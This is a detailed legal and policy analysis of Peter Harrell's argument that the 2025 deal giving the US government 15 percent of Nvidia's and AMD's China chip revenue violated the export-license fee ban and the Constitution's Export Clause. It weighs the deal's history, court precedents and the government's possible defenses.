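# Peter Harrell's case that the Nvidia and AMD revenue-share deal is an unconstitutional export tax

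## The 15 percent deal of August 2025 and what came of it

In August 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD, two American companies that design chips for artificial intelligence, would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. In return, the government would grant the export licenses the companies needed for those sales. Peter Harrell, a lawyer who works on international economic policy, argued that the deal violated both a 2018 statute that forbids the government to charge for export licenses and the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

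Harrell served in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. He has also been a visiting scholar at Georgetown's Institute of International Economic Law, held a post at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and practiced law privately. In an interview on 11 August, the day Trump confirmed the terms, he called the arrangement unprecedented and legally dubious, according to TBPN's digest, *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025). He also objected on policy grounds. He argued that a Commerce Department that earns money from licenses has a reason to approve them, and that a levy on American chips makes them more expensive relative to those of Chinese rivals such as Huawei, which undermines the administration's stated aim of keeping Chinese buyers dependent on American hardware.

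Little of the deal was carried out. Nvidia's general counsel has since testified that the company never paid the 15 percent, and it is not known whether AMD did.

### Licenses and the two chips

An export license is government permission to sell a controlled product to a given foreign buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides license applications for goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled products and another of foreign companies that sellers may supply only with permission. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that even where the rules set a "presumption of denial" for a country, BIS may consider a sale case by case and approve it.

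So a license requirement works as a ban only as long as BIS approves no licenses. BIS can start approving them without a new law or a new rule. That discretion is what the government had to offer Nvidia and AMD in the summer of 2025.

Nvidia and AMD designed the H20 and MI308 to comply with earlier export controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its leading AI processors. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that transferred data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later BIS switched to thresholds based on a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which restricted the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia then made the H20, an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, a combination that suits inference (running a trained AI model). AMD took a similar approach with the MI308, and SiliconANGLE (2025)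 describes both products as scaled-down processors that stayed under the limits.

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license through the end of Biden's term, even after BIS put China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, which the H20 uses, in December 2024.

### From a halt to a price

The Trump administration closed the gap in April 2025 by requiring a license for the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents. One concern was that the H20's high-speed connections could allow it to be used in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia faced a $5.5 billion charge, which Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* on the day the company disclosed it. AMD wrote off about $800 million in inventory and related costs in the second quarter of 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2025), it also warned that the restrictions would cost it $1.5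 billion in revenue over the year.

Then, in July, both companies said that the administration would let them resume sales (Associated Press, 2025). The Commerce Department began issuing licenses for the H20 on Friday 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, according to a Financial Times report carried by Fortune (2025). News broke that weekend that the companies had to pay for the licenses.

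Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference that Monday. He said Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions, and he had answered that Nvidia should "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release" (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%*, NPR). He said he had opened at 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down to 15. He also called the H20 obsolete. The word "because" matters legally, since Trump was describing money in exchange for permission rather than a tax that happened to fall on chip exporters or a payment toward the cost of policing where the chips went.

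(Huang haggled with Trump a second time, over a different chip, and the two episodes are easy to run together. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports Huang's testimony that for the more powerful H200 the president first asked for 50 percent, that Huang offered 15, and that they settled on 25. That figure belongs to the story of the 25 percent tariff of January 2026, not to the August deal.)

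Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the arrangement unique and asked on Bloomberg television, "now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" He said he could see it in other industries over time. Fortune, which quoted him, looked for precedents and found wartime seizures of mines and mills, bank bailouts and export subsidies, but no earlier case of the federal government claiming a percentage of a company's export revenue as a condition for letting it sell.

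The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, also said that the arrangement might spread to other companies. "The legality of it, the mechanics of it, is still being ironed out," she said in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *White House says it's still working on the 'legality'*, and she referred further questions to the Commerce Department. By then the president had announced the rate, named the companies and, if the Financial Times was right, begun issuing the licenses.

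### The Export Clause

The constitutional half of Harrell's case rests on the Export Clause (Article I, Section 9, Clause 5), which reads in full, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State."

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787 some delegates, Alexander Hamilton of New York among them, wanted the new federal government to be able to tax exports as well as imports. The southern "staple states", which lived by selling crops abroad, fiercely opposed the idea, and the clause gave them what they wanted. (The account is that of Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the clause's history, as Fortune summarizes it.)

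By 19 September 2025 the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, had also flagged the Export Clause and the statutory ban on license fees as possibly relevant to the deal. It cautioned that this would depend on "the facts as they continue to emerge", and those facts turned out to differ from what Trump's announcement had suggested.

### What Nvidia did

Nvidia published its quarterly results on 27 August, a little over two weeks after the press conference. In the filing that Capital Brief quotes, Nvidia wrote that the government had granted licenses in August for certain Chinese customers, that it had not yet shipped any H20s under them, and that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent of the revenue. It did not say that it had agreed to pay, and it noted that the government had published no regulation codifying the arrangement. The company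 warned that any request for a share of revenue might draw it into litigation, raise its costs and help competitors who faced no such demand.

The difference between a "deal" and an "expectation" had practical consequences for Nvidia. *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* (Crouse, 2025) reports a Bloomberg interview in which the company's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said, "If nothing shows up, I've got licenses." She did not think Nvidia had to pay until she saw "a true regulatory document". If she was right, the company could use the licenses without paying, and the 15 percent existed only in officials' statements.

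investingLive's *Nvidia (NVDA) call now* reports that Kress said on the earnings call that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in its third quarter if the geopolitical trouble cleared, and more if more orders came in. Fifteen percent of that would have brought the Treasury $300 million to $750 million for the quarter, or $1.2 billion to $3 billion over a full year at the same pace. These sums depend on sales that Nvidia thought too uncertain to count. Fortune (2025) reported that the company left those sales out of its $54 billion revenue forecast for the quarter.

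Part of the uncertainty came from Beijing. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had summoned Nvidia over suspicions that someone could track the H20 or switch it off remotely. Chinese companies were also under no obligation to buy the chips that a U.S. license allowed American companies to sell.

The clearest evidence about the money came on 2 December 2026, when Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions under oath in a closed session with two House committees investigating the company's export practices. The committees' chairmen released the transcript on 7 December (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). Teter confirmed that the administration had expected the 15 percent, and said he had pointed out that Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". *Trump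 Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reports that he gave the same two legal grounds as Harrell. He cited the Constitution and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute under which BIS controls chip exports, which he said "doesn't allow you to attach a fee" for a license.

Teter said that what Nvidia had shipped "wasn't very much" and that "we didn't pay any 15 percent". He also remembered the president "casting around" among possible charges of 5, 10, 15 and 25 percent while Huang explained how each would affect the business.

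Teter testified under oath, and his account fits what Nvidia told investors in August 2025, when it had every reason to describe the administration's demand accurately. Still, he is Nvidia's own lawyer, and the company benefits from appearing to have stood on principle. The refusal also shows little about what the administration would do if Nvidia sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s and kept all the money, because 15 percent of such small shipments would have been a minor sum.

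The testimony also does not give the government's side. In *THE AGENDA* (2026), the former congressional adviser Kurt Bardella urged Congress to demand the Commerce Department's and White House's records on the 15 percent charge, including any legal analysis. He wrote that someone in the government had either concluded that the charge was lawful or never asked. Sixteen months had passed since Leavitt said that the department was working on it.

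### What AMD did

AMD's position is less clear, partly because AMD shipped more. It reported no revenue from MI308 sales to China in the third quarter of 2025. On 4 December its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a conference in San Francisco that the company had licenses for some of the chips and was ready to pay the 15 percent if it shipped them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025). Kress had wanted a regulation first, but Su, at least in that report, set no such condition.

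AMD did ship chips to China, and put its MI308 revenue there at about $390 million for the fourth quarter of 2025. Sun (2026) reports that Su told investors the orders dated from earlier in 2025 and had waited for a license. TrendForce's *AMD 1Q Sales to Slip Despite $100M MI308 China Boost* (2026) gives the company's forecast of about $100 million more for the first quarter of 2026. At 15 percent, the government's share would be roughly $58.5 million for the fourth quarter and, if sales matched the forecast, $15 million for the first.

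It is unclear whether AMD paid the $58.5 million. In its annual report of February 2026, published after it had made the fourth-quarter sales, AMD described the 15 percent much as Nvidia had. It said that officials had expressed an expectation, that the government had published no regulation, and that any request for a share of the revenue "could subject us to litigation". This wording suggests that AMD had not paid, but it is a standard sort of risk warning and so is not conclusive. A payment might not stand out in the accounts either, because $58.5 million is less than a fifth of one percent of AMD's total revenue for 2025, which its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), an amended version of the same report, gives as $34.6 billion.

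## Harrell's argument that the deal was illegal

Harrell made his argument most fully in a podcast discussion published on 19 August in *Scaling Laws*, a series from the legal publication Lawfare (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). He spoke with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and two policy researchers, Janet Egan and Sam Winter-Levy. He had made parts of the case to reporters and interviewers the week before.

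The government had not published the terms of the deal, so Harrell began by saying what he did not know. He could not tell whether the 15 percent was a condition of the licenses, or whether it applied to gross or net revenue. He allowed that Nvidia might have promised something other than a payment to the government, such as spending 15 percent of the sales on American factories. He had seen similar confusion over the administration's trade agreements with the European Union and Japan, which Washington and the foreign governments described quite differently. He argued that the deal was probably illegal if Nvidia had to give the government a share of its revenue to get a license.

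Trump's account supported that assumption, since he said he wanted money because he was giving Nvidia a release. But Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* reports a BIS official's remark that the licenses did not spell out the payment as a condition. Some of the bureau's career staff, including lawyers, had learned of the arrangement from the news. Kress's later comment that Nvidia could use its licenses without paying also weakens the assumption. The best evidence of a link between the payment and the licenses is therefore Trump's statement, and no published document confirms that link.

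### The ban on license fees

Harrell first cited ECRA. Section 4815(c), in govinfo's official text of *Title 50* of the US Code, reads "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban also covers any "other authorization or other request" made under the export control regulations. It has no exception for small fees or for national security.

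Money that an applicant must pay to get a license is a fee in the ordinary sense, whether the government sets it as a flat sum or a percentage. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for a legal advocacy group, reads the provision the same way in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026). She points out that the revenue share applied to the same sales that the licenses authorized. Harrell said it was very hard to see how the government could reconcile such a charge with the statute.

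The wording leaves the government a little room to argue that the ban doesn't apply. Harrell paraphrased it as covering fees for "issuing" a license, but the text doesn't use that word. It lists submission, processing and consideration. A government lawyer could argue that the companies would owe money only once they sold chips, perhaps months after BIS had finished considering their applications. The distinction seems weak, because the ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad and Trump described the payment as what he wanted in exchange for saying yes.

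Harrell also read the ban as covering both demanding and collecting a fee. This matters more now that Nvidia has testified that it never paid, because on his reading the government could break the law by making a demand that the company ignored. It is less certain that the "expectation" described in Nvidia's filing amounts to a demand.

### Could a side deal escape the ban?

The government might answer that the companies agreed to the payment in a separate deal with the president, outside the licensing process, and that BIS charged nothing to consider their applications. The licenses contain no payment condition, which would support that account.

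Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at the Commerce Department under Biden and now practices law at Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". The government needs a law that allows it to demand the money, even if the payment is made outside that process. Geoffrey Gertz, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, thought there was a very good chance that courts would strike down the arrangement because it lacked clear legal authority. Nvidia's general counsel later gave the same reason for refusing to pay.

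Kendler did not say that the fee ban itself covers a side deal. Dong argues that the ban covers the 25 percent tariff of January 2026, because a payment companies must make to use a license is still the price of the license, wherever the government collects it. That reasoning applies at least as well to the August deal, for which the government had set up no separate procedure.

The government could also try to avoid ECRA by calling the 15 percent a revenue share rather than a fee. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, noted that neither the companies nor the administration described the payment as an export tax, and suggested this was partly because such a tax appears to be unconstitutional. But a compulsory payment to the Treasury that is not a fee for a service looks very much like a tax. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, which had not authorized this one.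 Denying that the payment was a fee would therefore strengthen the constitutional case against the government.

(Dong calls the payment a fee when she discusses ECRA and a tax when she discusses the Constitution. The two labels are compatible. A charge for a license that far exceeds the cost of handling the application is a license fee in everyday speech, and a court may still treat it as a tax.)

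### A flat ban on export taxes

Harrell described the Export Clause as one of several specific prohibitions on the federal government in Article I, Section 9. Others bar it from granting titles of nobility or passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish named people without a trial. The ban on export taxes is equally absolute, so neither a low rate nor a good reason makes such a tax acceptable. By contrast, a separate clause lets states tax imports and exports if Congress consents.

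Harrell had looked for earlier attempts to tax exports at scale and found none. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also found no precedent for charging an export fee. Rozenshtein, who teaches constitutional law, admitted on the podcast that he had not known the clause existed. Nobody had mentioned it when he worked on export controls at the Justice Department.

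That history only partly supports Harrell's argument. It suggests earlier administrations thought export taxes were off limits, but it also means no court has ruled on a deal quite like this one. The qualification "at scale" also matters, because the Supreme Court has decided several cases about federal taxes that affected exports. Vox's *The Nvidia chip deal that has Trump officials threatening to quit* (2025) points to *United States v. IBM*, from 1996.

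The nearest comparison Harrell could find was a fee that the State Department charges arms exporters. Companies that want to export fighter jets or munitions must register with the department, which he recalled as costing about $4,000 a year, with reductions for small exporters. The money is clearly tied to the cost of having someone at the department read the documents. It is a user fee, meaning a charge that pays for a government service and is matched to its cost, and the Export Clause allows those. TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle* also notes that the government may charge for permits and for costs associated with exports. (ECRA is stricter than the Constitution here, since it stops BIS from charging even a few dollars to process an application.)

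The 15 percent is hard to fit into that category. Even at the low end of Nvidia's sales estimate, the government would have received $300 million for one quarter, as much as 75,000 annual registrations at $4,000 each. Deciding whether to let a powerful chip go to China surely takes more work than reading a registration form, but not on that scale. Selling twice as many chips would also double Nvidia's payment without doubling the government's work.

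Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the Cato Institute, raised a different difficulty in an interview with Reason (2025). He said the Export Clause prohibits Congress from taxing exports, but here the president was imposing the charge. Reason suggested this might give Trump some leeway. However, the clause forbids the tax without mentioning Congress or specifying who might impose it. More importantly, the president has no taxing power of his own, so anyone who defends the charge on the ground that Congress had no part in it concedes that nobody with the power to tax approved it. Packard also said that a tax imposed by the president raises more basic problems about the separation of powers.

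### What the 15 percent was for

The president has wide discretion over export licenses, and the government can restrict a sale to reduce a security risk. Officials could have defended the 15 percent payment as part of export control if it had been that kind of restriction, but Harrell told Rozenshtein and colleagues that it was basically impossible to understand it that way.

An export control reduces a threat by changing what a company sells or who receives it. For example, the government can require a weaker chip or limit who may buy it. Taking 15 percent of the revenue does neither, so an H20 in a Chinese data center runs the same AI models whether or not the US Treasury received a share of the price.

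Harrell therefore thought the purpose of the deal was to raise money. On his account, Trump had accepted the argument that the H20 was an old chip and that it was better to keep Chinese customers on American hardware. In Harrell's view, Trump had decided the sales were safe and saw an opportunity to get money for the government.

Bessent's defense of the deal fits this account fairly well. According to a Fortune (2025) newsletter, he argued that the arrangement was acceptable because these chips raised no security concerns that required export controls. That would be a reason to let Nvidia sell the H20 without a license, as it had until April, but it does not explain the 15 percent payment. The payment would be no easier to justify if the chips were dangerous. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, made this point when he said the government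 should prohibit such sales, not make money from them.

The government's best reply may be that a levy raises the price of the chips, so fewer reach China. But Harrell thought Nvidia could either absorb the cost or pass it on to its customers, because the H20 was an older design that cost little to make and earned a high margin. If Nvidia absorbed the 15 percent, Chinese companies could buy the same number of chips at the same price. If it raised its prices, some of those companies would turn to Huawei, as Harrell had warned.

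Winter-Levy estimated on the podcast that the deal would raise about $600 million, based on the roughly $15 billion in sales he believed Nvidia had lost, although 15 percent of $15 billion is $2.25 billion. Either amount is tiny compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion, so it is fair to ask why the government would go to this trouble.

Rozenshtein guessed that Trump simply liked extracting things from powerful businessmen. Harrell declined to psychoanalyze the president and pointed to tax policy instead. He thought that Trump wanted to tax incomes less and trade more, and that Trump wrongly believed trade revenue cost the United States nothing. He also granted the investor Mark Cuban's online point that progressive Democrats had spent 20 years trying and failing to get more tax out of big technology companies, and that Trump was perhaps succeeding. These points don't affect the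 legal argument much, since the Export Clause has no minimum amount.

### Incentives and spread

Harrell's view of the payment also leads him to worry that the Commerce Department would approve licenses for the money. According to TBPN's summary of his 11 August interview, he added that the resulting distortions would be hard to audit or reverse.

The strength of that incentive depends on who gets the money. Harrell and Rozenshtein both assumed it would go to the government's general funds, in which case BIS would not gain a larger budget by approving more licenses. Pressure to approve them would more likely come from above, which is a plausible worry because the president had negotiated the rate himself. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser who works for the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, asked how the administration would make sure officials still judged applications on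 "facts and merit". Several other former officials and industry lawyers wondered whether companies could now strike similar deals to supply buyers on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign companies.

Harrell also worried that the government would start charging for other exports, such as high-bandwidth memory and other parts of the semiconductor supply chain. Trump had already talked about letting Nvidia sell China a reduced version of Blackwell, a much more advanced chip than the H20. On the podcast, Harrell said he would watch to see whether Trump treated the charges as a new tool or the deal remained a one-off. If such charges became routine, he expected another exporter to sue eventually, even though Nvidia and AMD probably would not.

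### How sure Harrell was

Harrell was more confident about the statute than about the Constitution. Assuming the payment was tied to the license, he thought it was unlikely to be legal under ECRA, and he offered no argument for the government. Vox described him as one of several lawyers who had immediately seen the deal as a clearly unconstitutional export tax. He was more measured on the podcast a few days later, where he said he would enjoy arguing the case and that the challenger "should be able to prevail", but he could see what the government would say in reply.

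Harrell expected the government to reply mainly that the H20 is made in Taiwan, so it may not count as an article exported "from any State". The government could add that Nvidia exports the chip's design from the United States, and that a design is intellectual property and arguably not an "article". Harrell thought the government might still be violating the statute even if it made these arguments. They would not help it with ECRA's fee ban, which applies to any license application under the act, wherever the company makes its chips.

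## How the argument fares against the Supreme Court's export tax cases

No court has ruled on the 15 percent deal, so the constitutional half of Harrell's case must rely on older Supreme Court decisions about tobacco, insurance and harbors. Those decisions leave little doubt that the 15 percent was a tax, but they offer much less guidance on whether a chip from Taiwan counts as an American export.

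### The tobacco stamp

The rule on user fees goes back to the Supreme Court's 1876 decision in *Pace v. Burgess*. Congress taxed manufactured tobacco at up to 32 cents a pound but exempted tobacco for export. To stop manufacturers from evading the tax by pretending their tobacco was going abroad, Congress required a stamp on every export package. The stamp cost 25 cents at first and 10 cents from 1872. A manufacturer in Richmond, Virginia, bought stamps for about four years and then sued for a refund.

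His lawyers argued that he had really been buying "the privilege of exporting", which was the same as paying for a license. They added that it made no difference whether Congress wanted to raise revenue or prevent fraud. The Constitutional Convention had voted eight states to three against limiting the Export Clause to taxes "for the purpose of revenue".

The manufacturer lost. Justice Joseph Bradley compared the charge to the fee for clearing a ship, and wrote that the stamp's purpose was to relieve tobacco of a tax. The price did not depend on the amount or value of the tobacco in the package. Bradley did not find it excessive, because he counted the whole cost of guarding against fraud as well as the paper, ink and printing. He accepted that the government might set a fee by an arbitrary rule if that was more convenient, but warned against a duty laid "under the pretext of fixing a fee".

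The manufacturer's argument closely resembles Harrell's complaint about Nvidia, and it failed. But Bradley rejected it because he thought it misdescribed the stamp, and he did not hold that the government may sell permission to export.

### The insurance tax

In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court considered a federal tax on insurance premiums paid to foreign companies. The tax was 4 cents on the dollar, whether or not the insured goods were exports. IBM shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries, which often insured the shipments with foreign companies. IBM paid the tax for 1975 to 1984 and sued for a refund.

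The government conceded that the Court had struck down a very similar tax in 1915. It asked the justices to overrule that decision and allow taxes that don't single out exports. They refused by six votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the framers had answered the southern states' fears "by completely denying to Congress the power to tax exports at all". A federal tax on goods being exported is therefore unconstitutional even if it applies equally to other goods. The 15 percent charge did single out exports, since it applied only to Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China.

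Thomas wrote that the Court had never carefully defined how closely a tax must be tied to exported goods before the clause forbids it, and he left that question open. A tax on insurance is not literally a tax on the insured goods, but the government had not disputed that it amounted to one. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined in dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought insurance was a separate service that the government could tax. Someone defending the 15 percent share would have to argue that it is not tied closely enough to the exported chips for the clause to forbid it.

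### The harbor tax

Two years later Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous Court in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Congress had charged shippers 0.125 percent of the value of the cargo they moved through American ports. The money went into a trust fund for maintaining harbors. U.S. Shoe paid the charge on its exports for three months in 1994 and protested. The Customs Service replied in a form letter that the charge was a user fee.

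After the IBM decision, the government could no longer defend the charge as a tax that treated everyone alike, so it could argue only that the charge was a user fee. Ginsburg noted that Congress had called it a tax, but she did not rely on the label alone, because Bradley had told courts to look at "things rather than names". Her main objection was that the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how much its owner uses a port. Port use depends on such things as the size of the ship, how long it stays, and whether it needs a dredged channel. A ship full of gravel may need more dredging than one carrying electronics, but the electronics exporter would pay far more. The government can still ask exporters to help pay for harbors, but a fee must "fairly match" their use of them.

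The government also cited a decision upholding a 1.5 percent charge on awards from the tribunal for claims between Iran and the United States. Ginsburg wrote that it did not govern because it involved a different and less restrictive part of the Constitution. Her reasoning would also make that decision less useful as a precedent for defending a percentage fee on chips.

Government Executive (1998) put the ruling's cost to the federal budget at about $250 million a year. Raising that much takes about $200 billion of cargo at 0.125 percent, but less than $1.7 billion of chip sales at 15 percent.

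### Applying the test to the 15 percent

Under the tobacco and harbor cases, the government may charge an exporter for a service if the amount roughly matches the cost of the service or the exporter's use of it. A charge that simply rises with the value of the goods fails that test, whatever officials call it.

The harbor tax that the Court struck down would have taken $125,000 from $100 million of chip exports. A 15 percent charge takes $15 million, or 120 times as much. If the company doubled its price and shipped the same boxes to the same buyer, both charges would double, but a stamp on each box would cost the same as before and BIS would have no more work to do.

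The government's best reply would be to use Bradley's generous accounting and say that the 15 percent helps pay for the whole system of export controls, including the investigators who look for smuggled chips. But the harbor tax went into a fund for harbors, and the Court still struck it down for exports. Nobody outside the government seemed to know where the chip money would go. Robert Goulder, a contributing editor at the publisher Tax Notes, said on its podcast *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports* that it was unclear who would collect the money or where they would deposit it.

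Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, saw no case for calling the payment a "fee". He said in the Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) that 15 percent of sales revenue was about as standard as a tax gets, and that he did not expect the arrangement to last. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, also concluded that the payment is a tax, arguing in an article for the Cato Institute that the companies were not paying to use any government service or facility. Goulder's colleague Joseph Thorndike granted that reasonable people disagree about whether the payment is a tax, "but not a lot", and that seems right. The deal's more serious defenders accept that the government wanted money from the companies but argue that the Export Clause does not apply.

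### Chips from Taiwan

The clause protects articles exported "from any State", so it may not cover chips shipped from Taiwan. Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States and pay the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. According to Reason, TSMC's Phoenix plant made only the companies' newest chips, which did not include the H20 or MI308. William Reinsch of CSIS pointed out that American export controls can apply to such chips even if they are not exported from a state. Packard, the Cato researcher, thought this gave the deal some additional legal cover.

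The older cases fit this defense rather well. As the Supreme Court recounted in the IBM case, in 1923 it struck down a tax on an export sale of baseball equipment because the goods had entered the course of exportation when the seller delivered them to the export carrier. If TSMC hands an H20 to a carrier in Taiwan and the carrier takes it to China, the chip is never in the course of exportation from an American state. The defense would be weaker for chips that pass through the United States first, as the government arranged in 2026.

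Harrell answered with an argument from purpose, telling Rozenshtein and colleagues that the clause was clearly meant to cover a tax on "what we all think of as an export". But the government also argued from purpose in the IBM case, and lost. It said that the framers had only wanted to protect the South from discriminatory taxes, and Thomas answered that the text was a better guide. Thomas's reliance on the text supports Harrell's argument about the word "Tax" but weakens his argument about the words "from any State".

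A challenger could argue that the deal taxes the export of the H20's design, which does leave the United States. The Court has applied the clause to taxes on things other than the exported goods themselves, including bills of lading (the shipping documents for a cargo), ship charters and marine insurance. By analogy, the challenger could say, a charge on each H20 sold burdens the export of its design, because Nvidia earns money from the design by selling chips. But in each of those cases, a physical cargo was also leaving an American port. The challenger would have to persuade a court to apply the clause without such a cargo and to treat a design as an "article", which is the second point Harrell expected the government to contest. These decisions don't settle either question.

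This is the strongest defense of the deal, and Harrell's view that the challenger should win looks somewhat optimistic. Even if the government won on this point, it would need a law authorizing the charge.

### The companies' consent

The administration could also argue that it made a bargain, since Nvidia and AMD wanted licenses, the president named a price, and nobody forced the companies to sell chips to China. The Tax Policy Center suspected that Trump and the companies were hinting at this argument to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes. It doubted that the payments were optional if the companies could not get licenses without them.

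Goulder observed that the only way to avoid the 15 percent was not to make the sale. The same is true of an ordinary sales tax, which is not usually considered voluntary just because shoppers can choose not to buy.

Somin's objection goes further because it applies even if the companies agreed willingly. He argued in his Cato Institute article that if consent were enough, the government could charge people extra taxes for protecting them from criminals or foreign armies. The framers gave the taxing power to the legislature partly to prevent that sort of extortion.

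Lawyers call this general idea the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The government's freedom to refuse someone a benefit doesn't entitle it to grant the benefit on condition that the person give up a constitutional protection. For example, a city that can deny a permit for a street fair cannot offer the permit in return for a promise never to criticize the mayor. The same reasoning would apply to export licenses. BIS can refuse an H20 sale or attach conditions about who uses the chips, but it can't use its licensing power to collect a tax that the Constitution forbids.

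The doctrine developed mainly around individual rights such as free speech, and a government lawyer might argue that a company can waive a protection against paying money. But waiver fits the Export Clause poorly, because the clause limits what the government may do. The ban on titles of nobility works the same way, and a citizen's willingness to accept a title does not make it lawful for the government to grant one.

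The facts also make consent a weak defense, at least for Nvidia, which refused to pay, according to its general counsel. The defense fits AMD better because AMD said it was ready to pay. Even if a company paid, that would not prove it had accepted the charge as lawful. The tobacco manufacturer, IBM and U.S. Shoe all paid before suing.

### A charge on revenue

Another defense is that the government wanted a share of the companies' revenue rather than a tax on the chips themselves. Relying on the Supreme Court's *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), Packard told Reason that the deal was likely legal for this reason, leaving aside the separation of powers.

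Peck bought goods in the United States and sold them abroad. In 1914 it made a net income of $30,173.66 from exporting and $12,436.24 from other business, and the government taxed the total under the new federal income tax. The company argued that taxing its export income was a tax on exports. The Court disagreed. Justice Willis Van Devanter reasoned that the government collected the tax after the goods had been sold and the expenses paid, when the company was free to use the money as it liked. The law also taxed export income the same way as other income.

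Neither reason applies well to the chip deal. An exporter that sells $100 million of chips and spends $100 million making and selling them has no net income, so it owes no income tax. Under a 15 percent charge on revenue, it would still owe $15 million. A charge on net revenue might look more like the tax in Peck's case, but the second difference would remain. Somin pointed out that the 15 percent was aimed at export revenue from particular chips, whereas the Court had approved only a general tax. Packard's own summary of the decision uses the words "generally applicable," which don't seem to describe a charge on two companies.

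The baseball case is a closer match. There, the Court refused to let the government apply even a general tax on sales to an export sale. In 1827, Chief Justice John Marshall scorned the idea that the government could escape the clause by calling a levy "a tax on the person, not on the article". Marshall's remark was an aside, however, and the government could cite Thomas's admission that the Court has never drawn the line carefully. Reinsch noticed that the charge depended on revenue rather than the number of chips, but he wrote for CSIS that courts would probably not accept the distinction.

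### A tax imposed by the president

Packard's other point, that the clause restrains Congress and not the president, has some support in the Court's language. Thomas wrote in the IBM case that the clause "expressly prohibits Congress from laying any tax or duty on exports". But the case concerned a tax that Congress had passed, so he had no reason to discuss presidents.

The Court came much closer to the question in February 2026, six months after Packard spoke, in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" importation and exportation in an emergency. The Supreme Court held that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the framers gave no part of the taxing power to the executive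 branch, and the government conceded that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. (Somin was one of the lawyers for a group of small businesses that challenged the tariffs, so he was hardly a neutral observer of the president's trade policy.)

Part of Roberts's reasoning bears directly on the chip deal. He wrote that if "regulate" included the power to tax, the law would let the president tax exports as well as imports, and the Constitution expressly forbids taxing exports. Five other justices joined that part of the opinion. The argument works only if the Export Clause applies to a tax that the president imposes, which Packard's reading denies. Because the case was about imports, a later court could treat the remark as a nonbinding aside. That court would still have to find a source for the president's power to charge the 15 percent, and after the ruling it could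 not be the emergency law.

### The defenses and ECRA

None of these four defenses rebuts the objection under ECRA, a point Harrell had already made about the Taiwan and design arguments. A license fee calculated from revenue is still a fee. The companies' agreement does not help much either, because Congress made no exception for fees that applicants are willing to pay.

Packard's point about Congress and the president weakens the government's position under the statute. Congress can amend ECRA if it wants BIS to charge for licenses, but until it does, the president has to follow the current law.

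## The 25 percent tariff that followed, and who could challenge it

Nvidia could ignore the 15 percent charge because the government had never put it into a regulation, but the next charge was harder to ignore. On 8 December 2025, according to a briefing on JD Supra, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, if the US government received 25 percent. The H200 was Nvidia's second-best AI chip and much more powerful than the H20. Trump did not specify what the 25 percent would be based on, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The White House said it would collect the money as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan.

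### How the tariff works

A tariff applies only to goods that enter the United States, and there was no reason to send an H200 there if it was made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The administration therefore needed both a tariff and a rule that would bring the chips into the country.

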